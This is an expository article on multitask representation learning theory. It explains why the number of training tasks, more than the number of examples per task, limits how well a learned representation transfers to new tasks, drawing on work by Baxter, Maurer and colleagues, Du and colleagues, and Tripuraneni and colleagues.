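# Why the number of training tasks limits how well a learned representation transfers to new tasks

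## Tasks, shared representations and two ways to judge what was learned

Multitask representation learning is a machine learning method that trains on many related problems at once to find one representation of the inputs that works for all of them. The representation turns a raw input, such as an image, into a short list of numbers called features. For each problem, a small predictor uses only those features. Some users need good predictors just for the problems they trained on. Others want to reuse the representation on later problems, with far fewer examples than they would need to start from scratch. One training run can serve both purposes, but a representation that works well on the training problems may not work well on new ones.

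The usual example, character recognition, goes back to Baxter's (1994) doctoral thesis, *Learning Internal Representations*. For the problem of recognising the digit "1", the most extreme representation would output "yes" for every image of a "1" and "no" for everything else. A learner using it would need hardly any examples to master that digit, but the same representation would be worthless for "2", the letter "k" or a Japanese character. The information needed to identify a good representation for characters therefore comes from a collection of recognition problems, not from any single one.

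Baxter's thesis started from the practical problem that a neural network flexible enough to learn anything needs more examples than anyone has. Researchers therefore restrict the network by hand, and for problems like character recognition they draw on their knowledge of similar problems. Baxter wanted the algorithm to learn from those similar problems directly. It would then have to generalise over problems as well as over examples, which *Learning Internal Representations* (Baxter, COLT 1995) described as generalisation "one level of abstraction higher" than the usual kind. *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2011) gives the fullest statement of the model. It first appeared in 2000, and later papers cite it under that year.

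### The environment and the training objective

A task is one learning problem, modelled as a probability distribution $\mu$ over pairs $(x, y)$ of an input and the correct output. For the task "recognise A", $x$ is an image and $y$ is 1 if the image shows an A and 0 otherwise. In Baxter's version, half the images show an A and half do not.

The environment, $\eta$, is a probability distribution over tasks. For characters, it gives the probability that each character comes up. Baxter treats the alphabet as 26 tasks with two answers each, whereas most engineers would treat it as one problem with 26 possible answers. We can ask how the learner will do on a character outside the training set only if each character is its own task. Tasks can also correspond to people. *Metalearning with Very Few Samples Per Task* (Aliakbarpour, Bairaktari and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of completing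 sentences in one person's email, where every writer has a different style but all of them share a great deal of structure.

Every predictor in the model consists of a representation and a head. The representation $h$, which all tasks share, maps a $d$-dimensional input to $K$ features. Each task has its own head $f$, which maps those features to a prediction. The learner chooses $h$ from a class $\mathcal{H}$ and each head from a class $\mathcal{F}$.

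In the simplest case both parts are linear: $h(x) = Bx$ for a matrix $B$ with $K$ rows and $d$ columns, and $f(z) = w \cdot z$ for a vector $w$ of length $K$. Images of 100 by 100 pixels have $d = 10{,}000$. If 50 features are enough, $B$ holds 500,000 numbers and each head holds 50. To learn a new character from scratch, a learner has to estimate 10,000 numbers, but with a good $B$ it only has to estimate 50. This reduction makes the method attractive, but relying on so few features is also risky, because a bad $B$ gives the new head nothing useful.

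The training data consist of $n$ examples from each of $T$ tasks. Write $(x_{ti}, y_{ti})$ for example $i$ of task $t$, and $\ell$ for the loss, a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes (2015), in *The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning*, state the joint training objective as

$$\text{minimise}\quad \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_t(h(x_{ti})),\, y_{ti}\big)\Big] \quad\text{over}\quad h \in \mathcal{H} \;\text{ and }\; f_1,\dots,f_T \in \mathcal{F}.$$

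The learner adjusts the single $h$ and the $T$ heads together to minimise the average loss over all $nT$ examples. The minimisers are $\hat h$ and $\hat f_1, \dots, \hat f_T$. Finding them exactly can be hard for a neural network, but most of the theory is only about how good they would be.

### Two risks, and what each one holds fixed

Multitask learning keeps the representation and all the heads, and applies them to the same $T$ tasks. The natural yardstick is the average expected loss on fresh examples of those tasks:

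$$R_{\text{train}}(h, f_1, \dots, f_T) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mu_t}\, \ell\big(f_t(h(x)),\, y\big).$$

Learning-to-learn keeps only the representation. The heads for the training tasks go in the bin, and the test is a task that the learner has never met. For that task the learner receives a sample $S$ of $m$ examples and picks the head $\hat f_{h,S}$ with the lowest average loss on $S$, leaving $h$ alone. The yardstick is the expected loss of the result:

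$$R_{\text{new}}(h) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu\sim\eta}\;\mathbb{E}_{S\sim\mu^m}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mu}\; \ell\big(\hat f_{h,S}(h(x)),\, y\big).$$

The three expectations follow the order of events from left to right. Spelled out for the whole life of a representation, from training to use, the random draws in learning-to-learn are these:

1. The environment supplies $T$ training tasks, independently of one another.
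2. Each training task supplies $n$ examples. The learner solves the joint objective and keeps $\hat h$.
3. The environment supplies one new task.
4. The new task supplies $m$ examples. The learner fits a head to them.
5. The new task supplies one more example, and the loss on it counts.

$R_{\text{new}}$ averages over draws 3, 4 and 5, with draws 1 and 2 held fixed because they happen before $\hat h$ is learned. When a theorem in this field states that $R_{\text{new}}(\hat h)$ is low "with probability at least $1-\delta$", the probability is over draws 1 and 2, and the chance of an unlucky outcome is at most $\delta$.

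In multitask learning, the $T$ tasks are given, so the only randomness is in the $n$ examples from each task. The definition of $R_{\text{train}}$ is the same whether the tasks were drawn from an environment or picked by hand.

Learning-to-learn has a source of error that multitask learning lacks. Baxter (2020), in *Theoretical Models of Learning to Learn*, a survey chapter written in the 1990s, notes that a learner may by bad luck get tasks that don't represent the environment, or examples that don't represent their tasks. Unrepresentative tasks cause task-sampling error. If draw 1 yields only round letters such as O, C and Q, the learner may never learn that straight strokes matter. Unrepresentative examples cause within-task error, which arises in draws 2 and 4. A learner judged by $R_{\text{train}}$ faces only within-task error.

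Both risks are averages, so they can be low even when the loss on some tasks is high. Baxter's article limits how common such tasks can be by using Markov's inequality, which bounds how often a non-negative quantity can greatly exceed its mean. If the expected loss on a new task is 0.02, then at most one task in ten can have an expected loss of 0.2 or more, though the character a user cares about could be among them.

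### Fitted heads and ideal heads

Papers differ over what happens in draw 4. Baxter's definition leaves it out. Each new task gets the best head in $\mathcal{F}$, as if the learner knew the task's distribution completely:

$$R_{\text{ideal}}(h) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu\sim\eta}\Big[\min_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mu}\,\ell\big(f(h(x)),\,y\big)\Big].$$

Aliakbarpour and colleagues score representations in the same way, whereas Maurer and colleagues fit the head to a finite sample. They assume this sample is as large as each training task's sample, so $m = n$. A fitted head cannot do better in expectation than the ideal one, so $R_{\text{ideal}}(h)$ is never larger than $R_{\text{new}}(h)$. The gap between them is the extra risk from learning the head from only $m$ examples.

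A small experiment in Baxter's 1995 paper shows that the gap can matter. The inputs were rings of ten pixels with a block of one to four adjacent pixels lit, giving 40 inputs. The tasks were the 14 non-constant yes-or-no functions that depend only on the length of the block. This environment is small enough to calculate both risks exactly. Baxter trained networks on between 1 and 21 tasks (drawn with replacement) and on up to 151 examples of each. A representation learned from a single task ignored position, but it almost merged blocks of one pixel with blocks of two. Its $R_{\text{ideal}}$ was still very small, because an ideal head with large enough weights could amplify the tiny difference between them. Representations learned from more tasks separated all four lengths cleanly, and new tasks then took fewer examples to learn. $R_{\text{ideal}}$ can miss that improvement, so $R_{\text{new}}$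 is the better measure for anyone who will have only a handful of examples of the new task.

Baxter and Bartlett, in *The Canonical Distortion Measure in Feature Space and 1-NN Classification*, tested the character example on 90,918 scanned images of 3,018 printed Japanese characters. They chose Japanese because English has so few letters that a learner would probably need all of them for training, leaving none for the test. Their network learned its features from 400 characters, and its classifiers for those characters had an average error of 2.85% on held-out images. They then froze the features and labelled images of all 3,018 characters by finding the most similar stored example. The error was 7.5%, compared with 4.8% for a system with hand-picked features.

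The 7.5% only roughly approximates $R_{\text{new}}$, because the test used a nearest-neighbour rule instead of fitted heads and included the 400 familiar characters. The other 2,618 were not wholly new either, since the network had been trained on them as a single "none of these" category. Still, features learned from 400 tasks transferred to thousands of distinctions that the network had not been trained to make.

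### The vocabulary of guarantees

A raw risk of 0.1 may be excellent or poor, depending on how hard the tasks are. Theorists therefore subtract the best value that anyone could reach with the same classes $\mathcal{H}$ and $\mathcal{F}$ and full knowledge of the distributions. The difference is the excess risk. For the training tasks it is $R_{\text{train}}(\hat h, \hat f_1, \dots, \hat f_T)$ minus the minimum of $R_{\text{train}}$. For new tasks, Maurer and colleagues define it as

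$$R_{\text{new}}(\hat h) - \min_{h\in\mathcal{H}} R_{\text{ideal}}(h).$$

The benchmark here uses ideal heads, but the learner has to fit its heads to data, so even a perfect representation can show some excess risk when $m$ is small.

In the realizable case, some allowed representation and heads fit every task without avoidable error. In the agnostic case, there may be none that do, and the learner is compared with the best that the classes offer, which may still be poor. Aliakbarpour and colleagues require perfect labelling in the realizable case. Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, assume that a true shared representation and true linear heads generate the outputs, up to random noise, so only the noise is unavoidable. For a single yes-or-no task, Baxter's survey gives a gap between training error and true error that shrinks like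 $\sqrt{v/n}$ in general and faster, like $v/n$, when a perfect predictor exists, ignoring constants and logarithms, where $v$ measures the complexity of the class. With $v = 100$ and $n = 10{,}000$, these are 0.1 and 0.01.

Complexity enters because the learner picks its predictor after seeing the data. Take one predictor, fixed in advance, with losses between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that its average loss on $n$ independent examples misses its expected loss by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. If the learner chooses among $N$ predictors, the averages for all $N$ have to be trustworthy at once, and the chance that at least one misleads is at most $N$ times as large. Setting that chance equal to $\delta$ and solving gives

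$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With a million candidates, 10,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the error is about 0.03. With a trillion candidates, it is about 0.04. The increase is small because the error depends on the number of candidates only through its logarithm. But the argument relies on independent draws, and it matters a great deal whether those draws are examples or whole tasks.

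Most useful classes are infinite, so theorists need a substitute for $\ln N$. Three recur in this literature:

- The VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For heads that split a $K$-dimensional space with a flat boundary it is $K+1$. Such a head can fit almost any $K+1$ labelled points perfectly, so a perfect fit on that few examples tells the learner nothing about the representation.
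- The covering number is the smallest number of functions such that every member of the class lies within a distance $\varepsilon$ of one of them. It replaces an infinite class with a finite list. For the neural-network representations in Baxter's article, with $W$ adjustable weights, its logarithm grows no faster than about $W \ln(1/\varepsilon)$.
- The Gaussian average measures how well the class can match pure random noise on the observed inputs. A class that matches noise easily will also pick up accidental patterns. Maurer and colleagues use it to avoid the extra logarithms that covering numbers bring.

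An upper bound guarantees that a particular method does no worse than a stated error. A lower bound proves that no method, or no method of some broad type, can do better than a stated error. The notation $O(\cdot)$ marks an upper bound up to a constant factor, and $\Omega(\cdot)$ marks a lower one. Two upper bounds cannot by themselves show that one problem is harder than another, because the weaker bound may only reflect a weaker proof. Baxter expected fewer tasks to be needed in practice than the worst-case upper bound in the 1995 paper. Maurer and colleagues compared an upper bound for shared learning with a lower bound for a large class of algorithms that learn each task alone, to show that sharing a representation helps.

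Papers in this field use the same letters for different quantities, and Baxter's notation is the easiest to misread. Baxter uses $n$ for the number of tasks, $m$ for the number of examples per task, and $f$ for the representation rather than the head. Du and colleagues have no entry for the environment because they impose conditions on how well the training tasks cover the new task instead of assuming that the training tasks are drawn at random.

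| Quantity | Letter | Baxter | Maurer and colleagues | Du and colleagues | Aliakbarpour and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training tasks | $T$ | $n$ | $T$ | $T$ | $t$ |
| Samples per training task | $n$ | $m$ | $n$ | $n_1$ | $n$ |
| Samples on the new task | $m$ | $m$ | $n$ | $n_2$ | $n_{\text{spec}}$ |
| Input dimensions | $d$ | $d$ | $d$ | $d$ | $d$ |
| Features | $K$ | $k$ | $K$ | $k$ | $k$ |
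| Task | $\mu$ | $P$ | $\mu$ | $\mu_t$ | $P$ |
| Environment | $\eta$ | $Q$ | $\eta$ | – | $\mathfrak{Q}$ |
| Representation | $h$ | $f$ | $h$ | $\phi$ | $h$ |
| Head | $f$ | $g$ | $f$ | $w_t$ | $f$ |

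## The guarantee for training tasks and the guarantee for new tasks

Maurer and colleagues proved an upper bound for each of the two risks. Both bounds apply to the minimisers of the joint training objective and use the same complexity measures, so readers can compare them term by term. The assumptions are mild. The loss lies between 0 and 1 and never changes by more than the prediction does. Each head has a Lipschitz constant of at most $L$, so its predictions for two feature vectors a distance $r$ apart differ by at most $Lr$.

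Write $\bar X$ for the $nT$ training inputs, $\|h(\bar X)\|$ for the length of the vector that lists all their features, and $G$ for the Gaussian average of the representation class on those inputs. For the training tasks, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the excess risk is at most

$$\underbrace{\frac{c_1 L\,G}{nT}}_{\text{representation}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{c_2\,Q\,\sup_h \|h(\bar X)\|}{n\sqrt{T}}}_{\text{heads}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sqrt{\frac{8\ln(4/\delta)}{nT}}}_{\text{confidence}}.$$

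For new tasks, with the same probability, the excess risk is at most

$$\underbrace{\frac{\sqrt{2\pi}\, L\,G}{T\sqrt{n}}}_{\text{representation}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sqrt{2\pi}\,Q'\,\sup_h \sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h(x)\|^2}{n}}}_{\text{heads}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sqrt{\frac{8\ln(4/\delta)}{T}}}_{\text{confidence}}.$$

Here $x$ is an input from a randomly drawn task, and $Q$ and $Q'$ measure how well the heads can match random noise, relative to the size of the features. The bound for the training tasks holds for any choice of $T$ tasks, but the bound for new tasks requires those $T$ tasks to be independent draws from the environment.

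The representation term is the price of choosing $h$ from data. It depends on the Gaussian average, which is

$$G = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_{h\in\mathcal{H}} \sum_{t,i,k} \gamma_{tik}\, h_k(x_{ti})\Big],$$

where each $\gamma_{tik}$ is an independent draw from the standard normal distribution. For one fixed $h$, the sum typically has a size of order $\sqrt{nT}$, because positive and negative noise mostly cancel. For many useful classes, including deep compositions of kernel methods, choosing the best $h$ multiplies this by a factor that does not grow with $n$ or $T$. If $G$ is of order $\sqrt{nT}$, the representation term is of order $\sqrt{nT}/(nT) = 1/\sqrt{nT}$ for the training tasks. For new tasks it is of order $\sqrt{nT}/(T\sqrt{n}) = 1/\sqrt{T}$, and $n$ has cancelled completely.

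The head term is of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ in both bounds. More tasks don't shrink it, since each extra task adds another head to learn along with its $n$ examples. The term can be much smaller than $1/\sqrt{n}$ if the features are specific, meaning each is close to zero on most inputs.

The confidence term accounts for the chance of an unlucky draw, and it differs between the two guarantees in the same way as the representation term. With 10,000 tasks, 100 examples per task and $\delta = 0.05$, it is 0.006 for the training tasks and 0.06 for new ones.

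### Where the factor √n disappears

Both proofs start from the same bound but apply it to different kinds of data points. If a learner sees $N$ independent data points and then picks a function from a class, the function's expected value exceeds its observed average by at most $\sqrt{2\pi}/N$ times the Gaussian average of the class, plus a confidence term of order $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/N}$.

For the training tasks, each data point is one example, so $N = nT$. The class is the set of losses $\ell(f_t(h(x_{ti})), y_{ti})$. Its Gaussian average splits into a part proportional to $L\,G$, which comes from the choice of representation, and a part that comes from the choice of heads. Dividing both by $nT$ gives the first two terms of the bound.

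For new tasks, a data point is an entire training set. Given a representation $h$, the $n$ examples of task $t$ boil down to a single number, the lowest average training loss that any head can reach:

$$\hat\ell_t(h) = \min_{f\in\mathcal{F}} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell\big(f(h(x_{ti})),\,y_{ti}\big).$$

There are $T$ such numbers, one for each independent draw from the environment, so $N = T$. The proof now divides by $T$ instead of $nT$, which costs a factor of $n$. It gets part of this back because each number is an average over $n$ examples and therefore reacts less to a change of representation than a sum would. For any two representations $h$ and $h'$,

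$$\big(\hat\ell_t(h) - \hat\ell_t(h')\big)^2 \;\le\; \frac{L^2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \|h(x_{ti}) - h'(x_{ti})\|^2.$$

Slepian's lemma, a comparison theorem for Gaussian processes, turns this inequality into an upper bound of $L\,G/\sqrt{n}$ on the Gaussian average of the $T$ numbers. The proof therefore loses a factor of $n$ and recovers $\sqrt{n}$, which accounts for the missing $\sqrt{n}$.

The inequality is tight when switching from $h$ to $h'$ changes the loss by the same amount on every example of a task. If the loss rises by 0.1 on every example, the average also rises by 0.1, whether $n$ is 10 or 10 million. If the loss rises on some examples and falls on others, the changes largely cancel and the average changes much less. The proof has to cover the worst case, so it assumes no cancellation. For some environments this makes the bound much larger than the error.

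The confidence term loses its $\sqrt{n}$ for a similar reason. Replacing one example can change the average training loss by at most $1/(nT)$, but replacing a whole task can change it by as much as $1/T$.

This argument only controls how well the $T$ training losses predict the training loss on a future task. The head term in the bound for new tasks accounts for the gap between that training loss and the task's loss on fresh examples.

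### The linear case in numbers

In the linear case, each of the $K$ features is the inner product of the input with some direction, and each head is a weight vector of length at most $B$. Let $\sigma^2$ be the mean squared length of the inputs and $\lambda$ the largest mean squared component that they have along any single direction. Then $G$ is at most $K\sigma\sqrt{nT}$. Leaving aside the confidence terms, which stay as they were, the bound for the training tasks becomes

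$$c_1 B\,\frac{K\sigma}{\sqrt{nT}} + c_2 B\sqrt{\frac{K\lambda}{n}}$$

and the bound for new tasks becomes

$$\sqrt{2\pi}\,B\left(\frac{K\sigma}{\sqrt{T}} + \sqrt{\frac{K\lambda}{n}}\right).$$

The same results hold, up to a constant factor, when each feature passes through a Lipschitz nonlinearity, so they also cover some two-layer neural networks.

Take $K = 5$ and inputs of length 1, and ignore the other factors for now:

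| | $T$ = 10,000, $n$ = 100 | $T$ = 10,000, $n$ = 10,000 | $T$ = 1,000,000, $n$ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation, training tasks: $K/\sqrt{nT}$ | 0.005 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Representation, new tasks: $K/\sqrt{T}$ | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Heads, both bounds: $\sqrt{K/n}$ | 0.22 | 0.022 | 0.22 |

Using a hundred times as many examples per task makes the representation term ten times smaller in the guarantee for the training tasks, but doesn't change it in the guarantee for new tasks. The term for new tasks shrinks only when there are more training tasks.

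These figures leave out $B$, $\lambda$ and the numerical constants. For new tasks the constant is explicit, $\sqrt{2\pi} \approx 2.5$, so with $B = 1$ the representation term is 0.125 instead of 0.05. Adding the confidence term of 0.06 gives about 0.18, where the largest possible loss is 1. No value of $n$ would lower this sum. With $B = 10$ the bound exceeds 1, so it guarantees nothing.

For the training tasks, Maurer and colleagues leave $c_1$ and $c_2$ as unspecified universal constants, because their proof has to control the representation and all the heads at once. Maurer and Pontil (2018), in *Excess risk bounds for multitask learning with trace norm regularization*, which first appeared in 2013, give another bound with explicit constants. Their method limits the sum of the singular values of the matrix of all the tasks' weights, which favours solutions with few features but does not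 fix the number. With $K = 5$, $nT$ equal to a million and weight vectors of length 1, their counterpart of the 0.005 in the table is about 0.024. This term contains an extra factor of order $\sqrt{\ln(nT)}$, but grows only like $\sqrt{K}$. Their proof works only for linear features.

The head term shows how much sharing a representation can help once there are enough tasks. The ratio $\sigma^2/\lambda$ acts as an effective dimension of the inputs. If the inputs have length 1 and spread evenly over $d$ dimensions, the ratio equals $d$, and the head term is of order $B\sqrt{K/(dn)}$. The standard bound for learning each task alone is of order $B/\sqrt{n}$, which is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{d/K}$. With 50 features, this factor is about 14 in 10,000 dimensions but only 1.1 in 60 dimensions, where sharing a representation helps very little.

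### One sample size for two purposes

Maurer and colleagues set $m = n$, so when $n$ rises from 100 to 10,000 in the table, the new task also gets 10,000 examples. That is part of the reason the head term falls from 0.22 to 0.022. Someone adapting the representation to a new task with 20 examples should not expect the same drop.

To separate the two sample sizes, split the gap between the risk on new tasks and the average training loss into three parts:

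$$\big[R_{\text{new}}(h) - R_{\text{ideal}}(h)\big] + \big[R_{\text{ideal}}(h) - \mathbb{E}\,\hat\ell(h)\big] + \Big[\mathbb{E}\,\hat\ell(h) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\hat\ell_t(h)\Big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}\,\hat\ell(h)$ is the expected training loss on a random task with $n$ examples. The difference between fitted and ideal heads depends on the new task's $m$ examples and is at most of order $1/\sqrt{m}$. The middle bracket is at most of order $1/\sqrt{n}$. It arises because heads fitted to $n$ examples make every representation look better than it is. The last bracket is the task-sampling part, of order $1/\sqrt{T}$. Large training sets therefore remove the distortion from overfitted training heads, but they do nothing for the other two parts of the bound.

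Tripuraneni, Jin and Jordan (2020), in *Provable Meta-Learning of Linear Representations*, read the result this way. They restate the linear bound for new tasks as

$$K\sqrt{\frac{d}{T}} + \sqrt{\frac{K}{m}},$$

up to logarithmic factors, and the number of examples per training task does not appear in it at all. Du and colleagues likewise attribute the head term to the new task's own sample.

### Learning half-spaces

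Maurer and colleagues work through one example in full, with inputs spread evenly over the unit sphere in $d$ dimensions. Each task is to classify which side of a flat boundary through the sphere's centre an input is on. The vectors perpendicular to these boundaries all lie in one unknown subspace of $K$ dimensions, so a learner that finds this subspace can ignore the other $d-K$ dimensions.

The bounds don't apply directly to the error rate, which jumps from 0 to 1 at the boundary, so Maurer and colleagues use a loss that declines gradually from 1 to 0 as a prediction becomes more confidently correct. This loss is never smaller than the error. To keep it low, the heads need large weights: in high dimensions, the inner product of an input with a fixed direction is usually only about $1/\sqrt{d}$. They set $B = \sqrt{d}/(2\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ limits the loss that would remain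 even with the ideal subspace and heads. Let $C = K\sqrt{d/T} + \sqrt{K/n}$, which adds a part for the representation to a part for the heads. The risk on new tasks is then at most

$$\varepsilon + \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\,\frac{C}{\varepsilon}$$

plus the same confidence term as before.

A smaller $\varepsilon$ lowers the unavoidable loss but requires larger weights, which increase the estimation error. With the best choice of $\varepsilon$, the bound is of order $\sqrt{C}$, plus the confidence term.

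The dimension $d$ appears only in the task part of the bound, which shrinks toward zero as the number of tasks $T$ grows. For this part to be small, $T$ must be well above $K^2d$, which the paper calls a safe choice. With $K = 5$ and $d = 1{,}000$, that means well above 25,000 tasks. For the task part to fall below the head part, $T$ has to exceed $Kdn$, which is 500,000 tasks at 100 examples each and 5 million at 1,000 examples each. With more examples per task, it therefore takes more tasks before the number of tasks stops being the main limit in the bound.

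The comparison is with algorithms that learn each task alone and have no preferred coordinate system, so that rotating the data simply rotates the answer. Kernel methods qualify, whereas the Lasso, which favours weights equal to zero, does not. With $n < d$ examples, every such algorithm has an error of at least

$$\frac{\sqrt{1 - n/d} \;-\; \sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/d}}{\pi}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. For $d = 100{,}000$ and $n = 10{,}000$ this is about 0.30, when guessing would give 0.50. Shared learning provably wins wherever its upper bound lies below this lower bound.

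The paper tests this theory in simulations with $d = 50$, $K = 2$ or $K = 5$, between 5 and 150 tasks ($T$), and between 5 and 150 examples per task ($n$). It evaluates the learned features on 50 new tasks and averages the results over 10 runs. The range of $n$ and $T$ in which sharing helped had much the same shape as the theory predicts. When $T$ was large, the learned features were close to the true ones even if $n$ was small. Overestimating the number of features did little harm, but underestimating it made the results much worse.

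Showing the predicted region, however, required a far larger scale than the experiments used: $d = 100{,}000$, up to 100,000 examples per task and up to $10^{11}$ tasks. At the largest setting in the experiments, with $K = 5$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the upper bound on the error rate is above 3, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. The paper attributes this partly to loose estimates that accumulate in both the upper and the lower bound. It also notes that its method is built for noisy problems and unlimited dimensions, strengths that a clean, finite-dimensional example does not use. The bounds therefore show fairly well how sample sizes trade off against each other, but they are unreliable for estimating how many tasks a project needs.

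### Baxter's sample sizes

Baxter had found the same asymmetry two decades earlier, but stated it in terms of sample sizes. In the 1995 paper, good performance on $T$ training tasks takes a number of examples per task of order

$$a + \frac{b}{T},$$

where $a$ is proportional to the logarithm of the covering number of the heads and $b$ to that of the representation class. Learning each task alone takes $a + b$ examples. The tasks split the cost of the representation between them, while each pays for its own head. For the representation to work on new tasks as well, the number of tasks must be of order $b$. A new task then needs only about $a$ examples.

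Baxter's later article applies this to neural networks with $K$ features and $W$ weights in the representation. Up to constants and a factor for accuracy, each of $T$ training tasks needs $K + W/T$ examples, and transfer to new tasks needs $W$ training tasks. Suppose $K = 50$ and $W = 500{,}000$. A task on its own would need about 500,000 examples. With 10,000 tasks, each needs only 100, of which 50 are for its head, but the guarantee for new tasks would require about 500,000 tasks. The accuracy factor is $\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$, or about 230 for an error of $\varepsilon = 0.1$, which raises the requirement to more than 100 million tasks. *Learning Model Bias* (2019), a paper by Baxter from the 1990s, gives a similar condition and notes that it "is very large".

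Solving these conditions for the error gives the same powers of $n$ and $T$ as in the later bounds. If the number of tasks must be at least $b/\varepsilon^2$, the error guaranteed by $T$ tasks is of order $\sqrt{b/T}$. If the number of examples per task must be at least $(a + b/T)/\varepsilon^2$, the error guaranteed by $n$ examples is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{a}{n} + \frac{b}{nT}}.$$

The proof in Baxter's article has two steps. The first compares the training sets with the $T$ true distributions that generated them, using all $nT$ examples. The second compares those $T$ distributions with the environment. This step uses no examples, so the condition on $T$ would be the same even if the learner knew every training task perfectly.

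Baxter was able to prove the necessity of only one of the two requirements, the number of examples per task. For networks whose units switch abruptly between two values, any algorithm that gets fewer than about $(K + W/T)/\varepsilon^2$ examples per task will fail on some set of $T$ tasks. So the sample size in the guarantee for training tasks is optimal up to constants and logarithmic factors. Baxter tried to prove in the same way that learning-to-learn requires on the order of $W$ tasks, but did not succeed.

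There was also evidence that transfer requires far fewer training tasks than the bound suggests. The features in the experiment with Japanese characters had several hundred thousand parameters, yet 400 training tasks were enough for them to transfer. This shows that the bound can be far too pessimistic, although one favourable environment can't refute a bound that has to cover every environment. Baxter suspected that the looseness came from the condition on the number of tasks, which doesn't depend on the size of the class of heads.

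### An upper bound that does not depend on n

The upper bounds proved by Baxter and by Maurer and colleagues do not establish whether more examples per task stop improving transfer beyond some point. For example, an excess risk of exactly $1/\sqrt{nT}$ would satisfy an upper bound of $1/\sqrt{T}$ for every $n$ and still fall as $n$ grows.

In some environments they do help. Tripuraneni and colleagues study linear regression in which all tasks share $K$ linear features and have similar input distributions, and the training tasks between them use every feature. For a method that estimates the features from averages over the pooled data, they prove that the mean squared error on a new task, beyond the unavoidable noise, is at most of order

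$$\frac{dK^2}{nT} + \frac{K}{m},$$

up to logarithmic factors. Take $d = 100$, $K = 5$ and $T = 10{,}000$. When $n$ rises from 100 to 10,000, the part due to the representation falls from 0.0025 to 0.000025. Even its square root, which is closer to the scale of the earlier bounds, falls from 0.05 to 0.005. The corresponding part of the bound by Maurer and colleagues, $K\sqrt{d/T}$, is 0.5 in both cases.

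A different algorithm might explain some of that gap, but Du and colleagues obtain a representation term of order $dK/(nT)$ for the joint training objective itself, which is the method Maurer and colleagues analysed. Under Du and colleagues' conditions, the method's error therefore falls as $n$ grows, and the bound from Maurer and colleagues does not show this decrease.

Both groups had to add assumptions to get their results. Du and colleagues state that drawing tasks independently from an environment is not enough to exploit large samples per task. Tripuraneni and colleagues accept that, without further assumptions, a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$ is in general the best possible. Maurer and colleagues support this with a brief example in which every task consists of a single repeated data point. Proving it requires a lower bound, which means finding an environment in which the error on new tasks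 stays above some level that depends on $T$, however many examples each training task has.

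## Why more data per task cannot repair an unlucky draw of tasks

The bounds so far cover a learner that searches a whole class of representations, but an unlucky draw of tasks causes problems even without a search. We can see this by fixing one representation $h$ in advance and asking how accurately we can estimate its quality across the environment from the training data.

To keep the heads out of the calculation, suppose that each task comes with its ideal head. Write $q(\mu)$ for the expected loss of $h$ on task $\mu$ with that head. The average of $q$ over the environment is $R_{\text{ideal}}(h)$, the number the learner wants to know. The loss on example $i$ of task $t$ is $q(\mu_t) + e_{ti}$, where $e_{ti}$ is the luck of that particular example and averages to zero within the task. The average loss over all $nT$ examples therefore misses the target by

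$$\underbrace{\Big[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} q(\mu_t) - R_{\text{ideal}}(h)\Big]}_{\text{luck of the tasks}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{nT}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_{ti}}_{\text{luck of the examples}}.$$

The luck of the tasks is an average of only $T$ independent quantities. If $q$ has standard deviation $\sigma_b$ between tasks, the variance of this part is $\sigma_b^2/T$. The luck of the examples is an average of $nT$ independent quantities. If losses have standard deviation $\sigma_w$ within a task, its variance is $\sigma_w^2/(nT)$. The two parts are uncorrelated, because the $e_{ti}$ average to zero whichever tasks come up, so their variances add:

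$$\text{variance of the estimate} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{T} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nT}.$$

Here is the formula with $\sigma_b = 0.2$ and $\sigma_w = 0.4$. The standard error is the square root of the variance and gives the typical size of the estimate's error.

| $T$ | $n$ | Total examples | $\sigma_b^2/T$ | $\sigma_w^2/(nT)$ | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100 | 2,500 | 0.0016 | 0.000064 | 0.041 |
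| 25 | 10,000 | 250,000 | 0.0016 | 0.00000064 | 0.040 |
| 100 | 25 | 2,500 | 0.0004 | 0.000064 | 0.022 |
| 2,500 | 1 | 2,500 | 0.000016 | 0.000064 | 0.009 |

With 25 tasks, a hundred times as much data per task lowers the standard error from 0.041 to 0.040. Spreading the original 2,500 examples over 100 tasks nearly halves the standard error. The last row makes tiny tasks look better than they are, though, because the calculation assumes every task already has an ideal head. A real learner has to fit each head, and it can't do that from one example.

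If a learner will face only the $T$ training tasks, its target is $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t q(\mu_t)$ instead of $R_{\text{ideal}}(h)$. With this target, the luck of the tasks in the formula for the miss is exactly zero, because that term becomes a quantity minus itself. Only the luck of the examples remains, with a standard error of $\sigma_w/\sqrt{nT}$. For 25 tasks, this is 0.008 with 100 examples each and 0.0008 with 10,000. The data and the estimate are the same as before, so the same estimate can be very precise for the training tasks but rough for the environment.

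### Surveys, trials and benchmarks

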